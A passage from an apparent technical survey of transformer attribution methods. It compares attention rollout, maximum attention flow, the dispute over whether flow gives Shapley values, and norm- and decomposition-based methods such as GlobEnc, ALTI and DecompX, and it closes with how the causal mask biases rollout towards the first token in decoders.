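Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads its weight over the set of most attended tokens and doesn't distinguish sharply among them. In the phrase "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, both methods gave fairly high weights to the subject "article" and to the misleading noun "systems", but rollout's weights were more concentrated.

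One reason is that long paths don't lose weight in flow as they do in rollout, so weak indirect links can add up. Another is that each token's flow is calculated separately, so a high score for one token doesn't lower the others. Several tokens can reach the maximum of 1 at the same time, and flow then can't rank them.

Adding uniform layers to the example shows the effect. Each cell lists the scores for "key", "cabinets" and CLS, in that order, traced from the top CLS vector.

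| Uniform layers above layer 1 | Rollout | Maximum flow | Normalized flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433, 0.167, 0.400 | 0.733, 0.317, 0.750 | 0.407, 0.176, 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.450, 0.225, 0.325 | 1.000, 0.650, 0.750 | 0.417, 0.271, 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.458, 0.254, 0.288 | 1.000, 0.850, 0.750 | 0.385, 0.327, 0.288 |

With three uniform layers, the flow scores are exactly the same whether the trace starts from CLS, "key" or "cabinets", and further uniform layers don't change them. Each score is the smaller of 1 and the token's column total in layer 1. Rollout only approaches a common profile, so switching to flow doesn't prevent convergence.

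Flow can also be flatter than raw attention. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues computed it for the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and T5 in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022). The flow scores had an average entropy of 3.54 to 3.63 bits, compared with 2.29 to 2.65 for last-layer attention averaged over heads and 4.09 for a uniform distribution. Flow also correlated much better than raw attention with how long people looked at each word. But when the researchers gave the classifier the highest-ranked words first, flow was less effective at producing the correct answer than sparser scores from small models trained for the task. Flatter scores may be better for studying reading than for finding the few words that decide a classification.

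### Computing time

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of attention flow as O(*d*²·*n*⁴) for *d* layers and *n* tokens. The network has about *dn* nodes and *dn*² edges. According to *A Fast Max Flow Algorithm* (2019), Orlin proved in 2013 that a maximum flow can be computed in time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges. That gives *d*²*n*³ for one input token and *d*²*n*⁴ for all of them. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, computing flow for all tokens takes about 10 trillion steps, compared with 3 million for one row of rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the running time of attention flow by 16.

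The computation required has discouraged researchers from using flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments for computational reasons, and *AtMan* (2023) judged it too computationally demanding for large language models. *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) compared attention with eye movements in 13 languages. Flow correlated with eye movements about as well as plain first-layer attention did but took substantially more computation, and the main analysis used first-layer attention.

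*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives a faster exact algorithm, whose running time grows only slightly more quickly than the number of edges. Computing attention flow for all *n* tokens would then take roughly *dn*³ operations, about the same as computing the full rollout matrix. The algorithm needs whole-number capacities, so the user would have to scale and round the attention weights. It could also still be slow on small networks, despite its good growth rate.

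Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, list an almost-linear algorithm from 2023 but implement a slower one from 2014. Their version of flow solves one network for the whole text instead of doing a separate calculation for each token. It took 2.3 seconds on the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", while rollout took 0.15 seconds.

### Shapley values

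Part of flow's appeal came from a claim that its scores are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a reward among people who earned it together. The people are called players, and a payoff function *v*(*S*) gives the reward that any group *S* of them could earn alone. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

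$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(P_{R,i} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_{R,i}\big) \Big]$$

Here *R* runs through the *n*! orders and $P_{R,i}$ is the group that joined before player *i*. These values are the only division of the payoff with the following four properties. The values add up to the full payoff. Players who always make the same difference get equal values. A player who never makes a difference gets zero. If the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's values add up too.

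In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) treated the tokens of one layer as players and the total flow through them as the payoff. They argued that tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each token would then add its own outflow to the total regardless of which other tokens were included, so that outflow would be its Shapley value.

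### The objection from shared capacity

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, replied that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity later in the network. In their counterexample, two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 to a vector in the next layer, but the only edge connecting that vector to the rest of the network has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, and adding the other doesn't increase the total.

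| Calculation | First token | Second token | Payoff of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with the flow recomputed for each group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One possible result of a single maximum-flow run | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate flows, as Metzger and colleagues define them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The single run violates the requirement that tokens making the same difference receive equal values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof avoids the competition by computing the flow only once, for the whole network, and then subtracting the outflow of any blocked token. With the flow fixed, the outflows are Shapley values, but they depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returned. In the two-layer example, the total flow from CLS to all three input tokens is 1, and "key" can receive anywhere from 0.067 to 0.733 of that without changing the total.

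Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raised this second objection and found that the problem is common in practice. They built each network in two equivalent ways, with the edges in one direction or the other. The total flow was the same, but the scores differed for every sentence they tested. They fixed this by adding a logarithmic penalty that keeps the flow on each edge away from zero and from its capacity, so that there is only one best solution. In the counterexample, this penalty would give each token about 0.25. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but they also compute the flow only once in their proof.

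Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that the scores are then trivially Shapley values. This definition also gives the two tokens in the counterexample a joint flow of 1.0, twice what the network can carry.

Any list of scores, including rollout shares, passes this test if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that rollout can't give Shapley values, but they assume a payoff in which removing a token redistributes attention to the others. So the Shapley property doesn't seem to be a reason to prefer flow to rollout, although *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still repeats the 2021 claim.

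### What a Shapley guarantee says about the output

Even a correct proof would apply only to the amount of flow in the attention graph. Like rollout, this graph omits the value vectors and the classifier, so swapping the labels "singular" and "plural" would reverse every prediction without changing any flow.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but say it does reflect the model's confidence. That can't be true when the trace starts from a single CLS vector, because every row of capacities sums to 1 and the total flow is therefore 1 for every text. The guarantee that a token with no effect scores zero is also of little use in an encoder, because the softmax makes every weight positive, so every token has some flow.

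Metzger and colleagues give an example in which attention flow assigns little weight to a token that changed the model's prediction. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" a 0.008 probability of being positive. Adding a smiling emoji raised the probability to 0.585 and changed the predicted label. Flow still ranked "killer" as the most important ordinary token and gave the emoji little weight, although some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to it.

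Shapley values can describe the model's output if the payoff is its prediction when only some of the tokens are present. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which is more than a million runs for 20 tokens, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample of subsets. KernelShap, a common way to do this, took 2.34 seconds on Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's test sentence, almost the same as attention flow. So at least for short texts, someone who wants Shapley values for a prediction has little reason to use attention flow instead.

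### Extending the network to decoders

Metzger and colleagues build a network for decoders in which each token connects only to its own position and later ones. The target is the top-layer vector at the last position so far, since the model predicts the next token from it. For encoder-decoder models, they also connect the encoder's final vectors to every decoder layer, using the decoder's cross-attention weights.

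The causal mask gives tokens different numbers of routes to the target. To correct for this, they require that if every edge has the same capacity *c*, every token must score *c*. They divide the flow from token *m*, when the model is predicting token *n*, by

$$1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$$

where *O* appears to be the number of tokens in the network. But *m* cancels, leaving 1 + *O* − *n*. Every token is therefore divided by the same number, and their ranking doesn't change.

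If there are at least two layers and every capacity is *c*, the flow from token *m* is (*n* − *m*)*c*. When the model is predicting the fifth token and *c* is 0.25, the first four tokens have flows of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing by *n* − *m* would give each token 0.25, as the condition requires. The printed formula gives the first token four times the score of the fourth.

This may affect their finding that the first token always contributes most to the flow in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a conversational model, regardless of the input. If their software uses the printed formula, some of that lead comes from the shape of the network, and attention sinks could account for the rest.

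Computing attention flow reportedly takes 1.4 to 2.1 seconds for a short GPT-2 prompt on a personal computer. The suggested shortcuts for larger models are skipping or averaging layers, or merging the pieces of a word into one node. These shortcuts change the flow network, so the scores are no longer the exact maximum flows of the original.

### Negation in machine translation

Translation models sometimes drop a negation, as in a Chinese example where a phrase meaning "unfortunately" became "fortunately". In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used attention flow to test whether this happens because information about the negation fails to reach the decoder. They computed the flow between the decoder's vectors and the embedding of each negation word, and took the largest value for each word.

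The average flow was between 0.70 and 0.91, whether the model had translated the negation or dropped it. In the fourth decoder layer of the English-to-Chinese model, it was 0.89 for translated negations and 0.91 for dropped ones. The correlation between flow and dropping was never stronger than 0.15. Tang and colleagues concluded that the information about negation had reached the decoder, and that analysing or manipulating attention was unlikely to stop the model from dropping negations.

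The second conclusion has better support than the first. A maximum flow measures how much information could have passed through the attention links, so a high value doesn't show that the information arrived. Taking the largest value over the decoder's positions also raises the scores, which leaves less room for the two groups to differ. The results do show that flow is a poor detector of this error. Tang and colleagues suggest mismatches in the training data as another cause. They estimated that 17.4 percent of the Chinese–English sentence pairs had a negation word on only one side, though the word lists they used misclassified 30 of the 100 pairs they checked by hand.

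### Later uses of attention as a flow network

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also changed the capacities. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which makes the capacities depend on the predicted class, and set negative products to zero. In their test sentence about the dog, plain attention flow spread its scores almost evenly and did not show that "smart" was important. With the new capacities, "smart" and "cute" stood out.

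*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowTracer, a more recent method for finding the tokens that matter most in a language model's written reasoning. It still uses the term "capacities" but doesn't calculate a maximum flow. It averages attention over heads and layers into a single network of tokens, then reweights the edges so that everything leaving the question eventually reaches the answer. Each token passes on what it receives in fixed proportions, so the calculation is more like rollout than attention flow.

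They tested FlowTracer on GSM8K mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base by blocking attention to a fifth of the tokens and having the model regenerate its answer. Blocking the highest-scoring tokens changed the answer in 45.9 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for random tokens and 14.9 percent for the lowest-scoring ones. Many of the high-scoring tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. They then used the scores to give high-scoring tokens more weight in reinforcement learning, which added only 2.2 to 4.5 percent to the training time.

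## Choosing how much weight the residual connection and each token receive

Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight and treats a large attention weight as a large contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists this version of rollout as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. Both assumptions can be tested, because a forward pass computes the vectors that attention and the residual connection each contribute.

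### Splitting a layer's output into one vector per token

A layer multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the token adds. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured these additions in BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They split what each layer computes, up to the normalization that follows attention, into one vector for each position that enters the layer. For head *h*, let $f^h(x_j)$ be the value vector of position *j* after the head's part of the output matrix. The contribution of position *j* to position *i*, before normalization, is

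$$u_{ij} = \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j) \quad (j \ne i), \qquad u_{ii} = \sum_h \alpha_{ii}^h f^h(x_i) + x_i$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight, and the extra $x_i$ is the residual connection. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned factors γ and adds a learned vector β. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the division uses a single number $s_i$ for the whole vector, so each contribution can go through normalization separately:

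$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j F_{ij} + \beta, \qquad F_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - m(u_{ij})}{s_i} \odot \gamma$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The length, or norm, of the vector $F_{ij}$ measures how much position *j* contributes to position *i*, so this method is called norm-based analysis.

The vectors and β add up exactly to the real output, but the split holds the attention weights and the standard deviation fixed. Changing a token would change both, and the vectors' lengths don't include that effect.

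### The measured context share

The context share of a vector is the part that comes from other positions. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the contributions of all other positions and compare the length of the result with that of the position's own contribution:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} F_{ij} \rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} F_{ij} \rVert + \lVert F_{ii} \rVert}$$

They ran the models on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. The table gives the average context share, in percent, calculated in five ways.

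| Calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Vector lengths, attention alone | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights averaged with the identity matrix, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout's assumption therefore makes the context share about 2.5 to 3 times too large in these models. Rollout computes this share as the mixing weight λ times the attention to other positions, so the measured shares correspond to a λ of about 0.19 for BERT-base and 0.17 for RoBERTa-base.

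Attention adds so little partly because the value and output matrices shrink the vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that these matrices multiply a typical vector's length by 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Attention also tends to give large weights to tokens whose transformed vectors are short, as with attention sinks. The normalization then shrinks attention's contribution further relative to the residual connection.

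A single λ is still a simplification, since the context share of individual vectors in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent and was generally higher in earlier layers. Mask symbols in the middle and later layers had average shares of 19 to 30 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for all tokens, presumably because BERT has to predict the missing word from its context. Frequent words also had higher context shares than rare ones, but not in the smaller versions of BERT.

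The average also varied with model size. It was 37 percent in BERT-tiny and 15 percent in BERT-large, so one half may have been a better approximation for Abnar and Zuidema's small verb model than for BERT-base. Left-to-right models need separate measurements for each layer.

These shares leave out the feed-forward part of each layer. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the norm-based analysis to include it.

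### Rollout with a mixing weight of 0.2

Changing λ in rollout only requires replacing 0.5*W* + 0.5*I* with λ*W* + (1 − λ)*I*. With λ = 0.2, the first layer of the "key", "cabinets" and CLS example becomes

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.92 & 0.04 & 0.04 \\ 0.08 & 0.88 & 0.04 \\ 0.16 & 0.02 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, whose attention is uniform, CLS now has a weight of 0.867 on itself and 0.067 on each of the other two positions. Multiplying the layers gives CLS the profile (0.205, 0.079, 0.716) instead of (0.433, 0.167, 0.400), so the CLS token's own embedding replaces "key" as the largest contributor. The ratio between the two words' contributions is still 72 to 28.

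A smaller λ also slows the convergence of the rows. Each uniform layer keeps 80 percent of the differences between positions instead of half, so five such layers leave 33 percent of them instead of 3 percent. In a 12-layer model, the path that follows the residual connection through every layer has a weight of 6.9 percent instead of 0.02 percent, much closer to the 10.7 percent that Brunner and colleagues measured with gradients. Much of the convergence in ordinary rollout may therefore come from a mixing weight that is too large.

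### Whether attention weights are unique

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same head output. For example, if a head has only one dimension and the values of "key", "cabinets" and CLS are 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. "Cabinets" has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but every later layer would receive the same vector.

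A head's output is *AT*, where *A* is the attention matrix and row *j* of *T* is position *j*'s value vector multiplied by the output matrix. The rank of *T* is at most the head dimension $d_v$, so if the number of tokens *n* is larger than $d_v$, the row vectors *a* that satisfy *aT* = 0 form a space of at least *n* − $d_v$ dimensions, called the left null space of *T*. Adding any of these vectors to a row of *A* doesn't change the output.

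The new weights must also be positive and sum to 1. The sum stays at 1 if the entries of *a* add up to zero, which removes at most one dimension. Softmax weights are all positive, so the new weights stay positive if *a* is multiplied by a small enough number. For a 128-token text in BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, a head's weights could therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting its output.

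Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output by subtracting each row's projection onto the null space. In BERT, effective attention matched raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. Effective attention also lacked raw attention's peak at separators in the middle layers, which supports the view that attention to separators acts as a no-op.

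In the small example, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for both sets of weights. It is unique, but it can misrepresent how much each token contributed to the head's output. With the first set of weights, "cabinets" supplied 0.6 of the output and CLS supplied 0.4, but multiplying the effective weights by the values gives 0.2 for "cabinets" and 0.8 for CLS. Effective weights can also be negative and need not sum to 1, so multiplying them across layers doesn't produce shares.

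Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof doesn't account for how a head produces its weights. The score matrix before the softmax is a product of queries and keys, so its rank can't exceed the key dimension, which is also 64 in a standard head. To test whether this rules out the alternatives, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. Every one required a score matrix with a rank equal to the number of tokens, which is more than 64, so the head couldn't have produced it.

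This makes alternative weights harder to obtain, but doesn't show that none exist. The experiment changed all the rows at once and chose the changes at random. Changing a single row raises the rank of the score matrix by at most 1, so a head that doesn't use all 64 dimensions could still produce such an alternative. Bhardwaj and colleagues also conclude that the weights can be non-unique, and they propose changes to the architecture, one of which uses value vectors of 512 numbers. This made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Models with this change classified text about as well as the standard design or better, but they tested only one-layer models.

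The non-uniqueness of the weights seems less of a problem for tracing, because the weights from the forward pass are known and the norm-based split describes what the head did with them. It would be a problem for anyone who treated the weights as evidence that a particular token was necessary, since different weights might have had the same effect.

### GlobEnc

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does, but builds them from vector lengths instead of attention weights. It extends the split to the second residual connection and normalization in each layer, but leaves out the feed-forward network. The lengths already include the residual connections, so *GlobEnc* doesn't average its matrices with the identity.

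They compared several versions on BERT models trained to classify sentiment (SST-2), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detect hate speech (HateXplain). The table lists each version's average rank correlation with a reference, the gradient multiplied by the input embedding.

| Matrices multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, λ = 0.5 (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
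| Attention weights, measured context shares | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, λ = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc, with both normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row uses a different mixing weight for every position and layer. To build these matrices, one removes each position's attention to itself, rescales the rest to sum to 1 and multiplies it by the measured context share. The remaining share goes on the diagonal. Using these varying weights raised the correlations by 0.32 to 0.43. Replacing attention weights with lengths while keeping λ at one half helped more on SST-2 and MNLI, but slightly less on HateXplain. Fixing λ at one half and relying on attention weights therefore both seem to distort rollout's scores.

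Adding the first normalization alone removed almost all of the agreement. Both normalizations multiply a few dimensions by unusually large or small factors, and Modarressi and colleagues found that these factors work in opposite directions. A method that includes only one normalization exaggerates those dimensions, so including more of the model doesn't always make a trace more accurate.

### ALTI

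ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, also multiplies matrices, but it measures contributions by distance instead of length. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) object that length ignores whether a contribution points towards or away from the output, and that squaring the entries lets a few very large dimensions dominate.

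ALTI takes the same vectors from the split by Kobayashi and colleagues and computes the distance from each one to the layer's output $y_i$. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - F_{ij} \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

Subtracting position *j*'s contribution from the output leaves $y_i - F_{ij}$. The numerator measures how much this subtraction shortens the output in Manhattan length. If the output stays the same length or grows, the score is zero.

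Suppose the contributions of "key", "cabinets" and CLS are (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (4, 1), which add up to (4, 3). The vectors for "key" and "cabinets" have the same length, so a norm-based method gives each 26 percent. ALTI gives "key" 37.5 percent, CLS 62.5 percent and "cabinets" zero, because the contribution of "cabinets" has the opposite sign to the output in the first dimension. But this treats "cabinets" like a token with no effect, even though it changed the output.

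Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing the highest-ranked tokens, up to half of the total, and separately by keeping only those tokens. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted class for BERT. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall a lot when the top tokens are removed and only a little when they alone are kept. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

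| Method | SST-2, top tokens removed | SST-2, only top tokens kept | Verb number, top tokens removed | Verb number, only top tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

The verb-number task is the same kind that Abnar and Zuidema used, though here BERT had to predict the number of a masked verb. Rollout did much worse on it than the other methods. Removing tokens creates unusual inputs, as blank-out does, but this affects all the methods compared.

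Most of ALTI's advantage over norm-based scores comes from using distance to the output. On SST-2, a version with ordinary Euclidean distance scored 0.300 when the top tokens were removed, while vector lengths alone scored 0.134. Adding the second normalization made almost no difference to ALTI, although it was essential for GlobEnc. This may be because ALTI uses Manhattan distance, which is less sensitive to a few extreme dimensions.

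### DecompX

GlobEnc and ALTI discard the direction of each contribution by reducing it to a single number before multiplying across layers. Suppose that after layer 1, the vector at position 5 is the sum of (3, 0) from "key" and (0, 1) from "cabinets". Measured by length, 75 percent of it comes from "key". If the next layer copies only the second coordinate to CLS, everything CLS receives from position 5 comes from "cabinets", but multiplying the shares still attributes 75 percent of it to "key".

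*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the vectors separate throughout the model. Each position carries one component vector for every input token, and the components add up to the position's real vector. At each layer, DecompX applies the value and output matrices to every component, combines the results using the original attention weights, adds the residual connection, and then applies the normalization with the original standard deviation. It also divides learned constants such as β among the tokens, giving more to components that are longer or more closely aligned with the constant.

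The feed-forward network is harder to decompose because its activation function isn't linear. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the unit's input and output, so the components still add up to the correct output. This can hide an interaction between tokens. If a unit outputs zero for any negative input and receives 3 from "key" and −4 from "cabinets", its total input is −1, so its output is zero and the line is flat. Both tokens get a contribution of zero, although "cabinets" prevented "key" from having an effect.

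Finally, DecompX passes the CLS components through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class. Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI can't give separate scores for each class. Rollout weighted by gradients can, but its scores don't add up to the model's class score.

The next table shows how much the probability of BERT's predicted class fell on average when mask symbols replaced the highest-ranked tokens. In QNLI, the model judges whether a passage answers a question.

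| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

With only the top 10 percent of tokens on SST-2, accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89 percent. It fell by 7.34 points with the best competing vector-based method and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

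Keeping the vectors separate accounts for only part of this advantage. Leaving out the classifier reduced DecompX's scores more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the learned constants. But even without the feed-forward networks and constants, propagating vectors worked better than GlobEnc's multiplication. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) also describes GlobEnc as losing information that DecompX retains.

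### Newer decompositions for language models

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that generate text. It also fixes the attention weights and carries one component per token, but it divides each feed-forward unit's output with a softmax. Under its formula, every share is positive, and even a token whose component is zero gets some of the output, because the exponential of zero is 1.

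Hong and colleagues masked high-scoring tokens in Llama-2-13b-chat on factual questions and on sentences where the model must identify the right person. Masking the tokens that DePass scored highest affected the answer more than masking those chosen by rollout or several gradient methods. When the model received only the top tokens, all the methods performed about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. They don't report a comparison with ALTI or DecompX.

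Another experiment used DePass to find and mask misleading text in a prompt. False information reduced Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on simple facts from 57.5 to 10.2 percent, and masking raised it to 43.1 percent. An earlier method that evaluated each token by its own internal vector reached 25.7 percent. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but worse for two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

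No method seems best for every model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that trace the score of the predicted word. ALTI-Logit is a successor to ALTI. AttnLRP passes the score backwards through the network and, unlike the methods above, also traces the attention weights back to the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in each of about 29,000 sentences. For GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit succeeded in 86.7 percent of cases and AttnLRP in 70.5 percent. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 69.0 and 88.4 percent. They couldn't explain the reversal, since the two models have similar architectures. They left out rollout because earlier studies had found it inferior.

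### What each choice costs and when it changes the ranking

Using a different λ takes no more computation than ordinary rollout. Measuring λ requires the value vectors and the weights of the output matrix and normalization, but no gradients. Modarressi and colleagues computed GlobEnc and the other matrices in their comparison for 256 short texts in 5 seconds, while a gradient-based map of the same texts took about 2 hours. But the code depends on the architecture. Arras and colleagues had to adapt ALTI-Logit to Llama, and decided against adapting it to BERT because that would have required a substantial redesign.

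GlobEnc and ALTI can process one position at a time and keep a single number for each pair of tokens. DecompX and DePass must keep a whole vector for each pair until the next layer has used it. For 8,192 tokens and vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, these vectors take up about 550 gigabytes, compared with 134 megabytes for an averaged attention matrix. A causal mask could halve both figures. DecompX and DePass are therefore practical for sentences and short prompts, but need a lot of memory for long documents.

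Changing λ can change the ranking of tokens, depending on the paths their information takes to CLS. Each additional attention step multiplies a path's weight by λ/(1 − λ), which is 1 when λ is 0.5 and 0.25 when λ is 0.2. Lowering λ therefore favours tokens that reach CLS directly over those that reach it through other positions. In the earlier example, "key" also had more weight than "cabinets" on the direct paths, so their order stayed the same.

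Suppose that in layer 1, "cabinets" attends only to "key", while CLS gives "key" a weight of 0.2 and itself 0.8. In layer 2, CLS attends only to "cabinets". With λ at 0.5, the share of "key" in the top CLS vector is 0.30 and that of "cabinets" is 0.25. With λ at 0.2, the shares are 0.07 and 0.16, so "cabinets" now has the larger share. Computing rollout with both values shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of λ.

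Replacing attention weights with vector lengths matters most when a heavily attended token has a short value vector, as attention sinks often do. Adjusting λ cannot correct for the short vector, because λ changes the balance between attention and the residual connection but not between tokens within a row of attention. ALTI can change the ranking of tokens further when their contributions point in different directions. DecompX is better for questions about a particular class, such as which words supported "plural" over "singular", because its scores include the classifier.

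## Applying rollout to models that read from left to right

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow only on encoders. They warned that both methods would favour the first tokens of a text in left-to-right decoders. They advised normalizing first for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but gave no formula. Almost all large language models are now decoders, so the warning applies to most uses of rollout today.

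### Why the first token gains with every layer

Take three tokens and uniform causal attention, which is as even as the mask allows. Without a residual path, the matrix for one layer is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the first token's share of the last position is 0.333. In the second layer, the last position again draws equally on all three positions, but the first token now makes up all of position 1, half of position 2 and a third of position 3. Its share of the last position is the average of these, 0.611. After a third layer, the share is 0.787, although no layer gives the first position extra weight.

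The causal mask concentrates rollout on the first token because paths can only lead backwards. Each attention step down through the layers either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one, and a path that reaches position 1 stays there because position 1 attends only to itself. The rows of the rollout matrix therefore usually converge to the same limit for every text, with all the weight on the first token, whereas in an encoder they tend to converge to a profile that depends on the attention weights.

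The residual connection slows the convergence. The table gives the last position's rollout profile over the three tokens for three mixing weights.

| Layers | λ = 1 (attention only) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 | 0.066, 0.063, 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.787, 0.176, 0.037 | 0.453, 0.251, 0.296 | 0.098, 0.089, 0.813 |
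| 12 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.944, 0.048, 0.008 | 0.356, 0.207, 0.437 |

With the original setting of λ = 0.5, rollout through twelve layers assigns 94 percent of the weight to the first token. With λ = 0.1 and the same number of layers, the weight is high at both ends of the sequence and low in the middle.

Longer texts don't help much. With uniform causal attention over *n* tokens, a path from the last position takes an average of

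$$1 + \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

attention steps to reach the first token. That is 2.5 steps for three tokens, 7.1 for 256 and only 9.2 for 2,048. In a 36-layer model with λ = 0.5, the average path has 18 attention steps, so for 256 tokens nearly all the weight ends up on the first one. With λ = 0.1, the average path has 3.6 steps, and most paths stop short of it.

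Counting routes shows the same bias. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) calculates that in a 28-layer decoder, the token just before the last position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Rollout adds up all of the distant token's routes, even though each one may be very weak.

### The proof that attention-only traces converge

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the convergence doesn't require uniform attention. Their theorem covers networks of single-head attention layers with a causal mask and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. It assumes that a single constant bounds the size of the query and key matrices in all layers, and that the products of the value matrices stay bounded however many layers there are.

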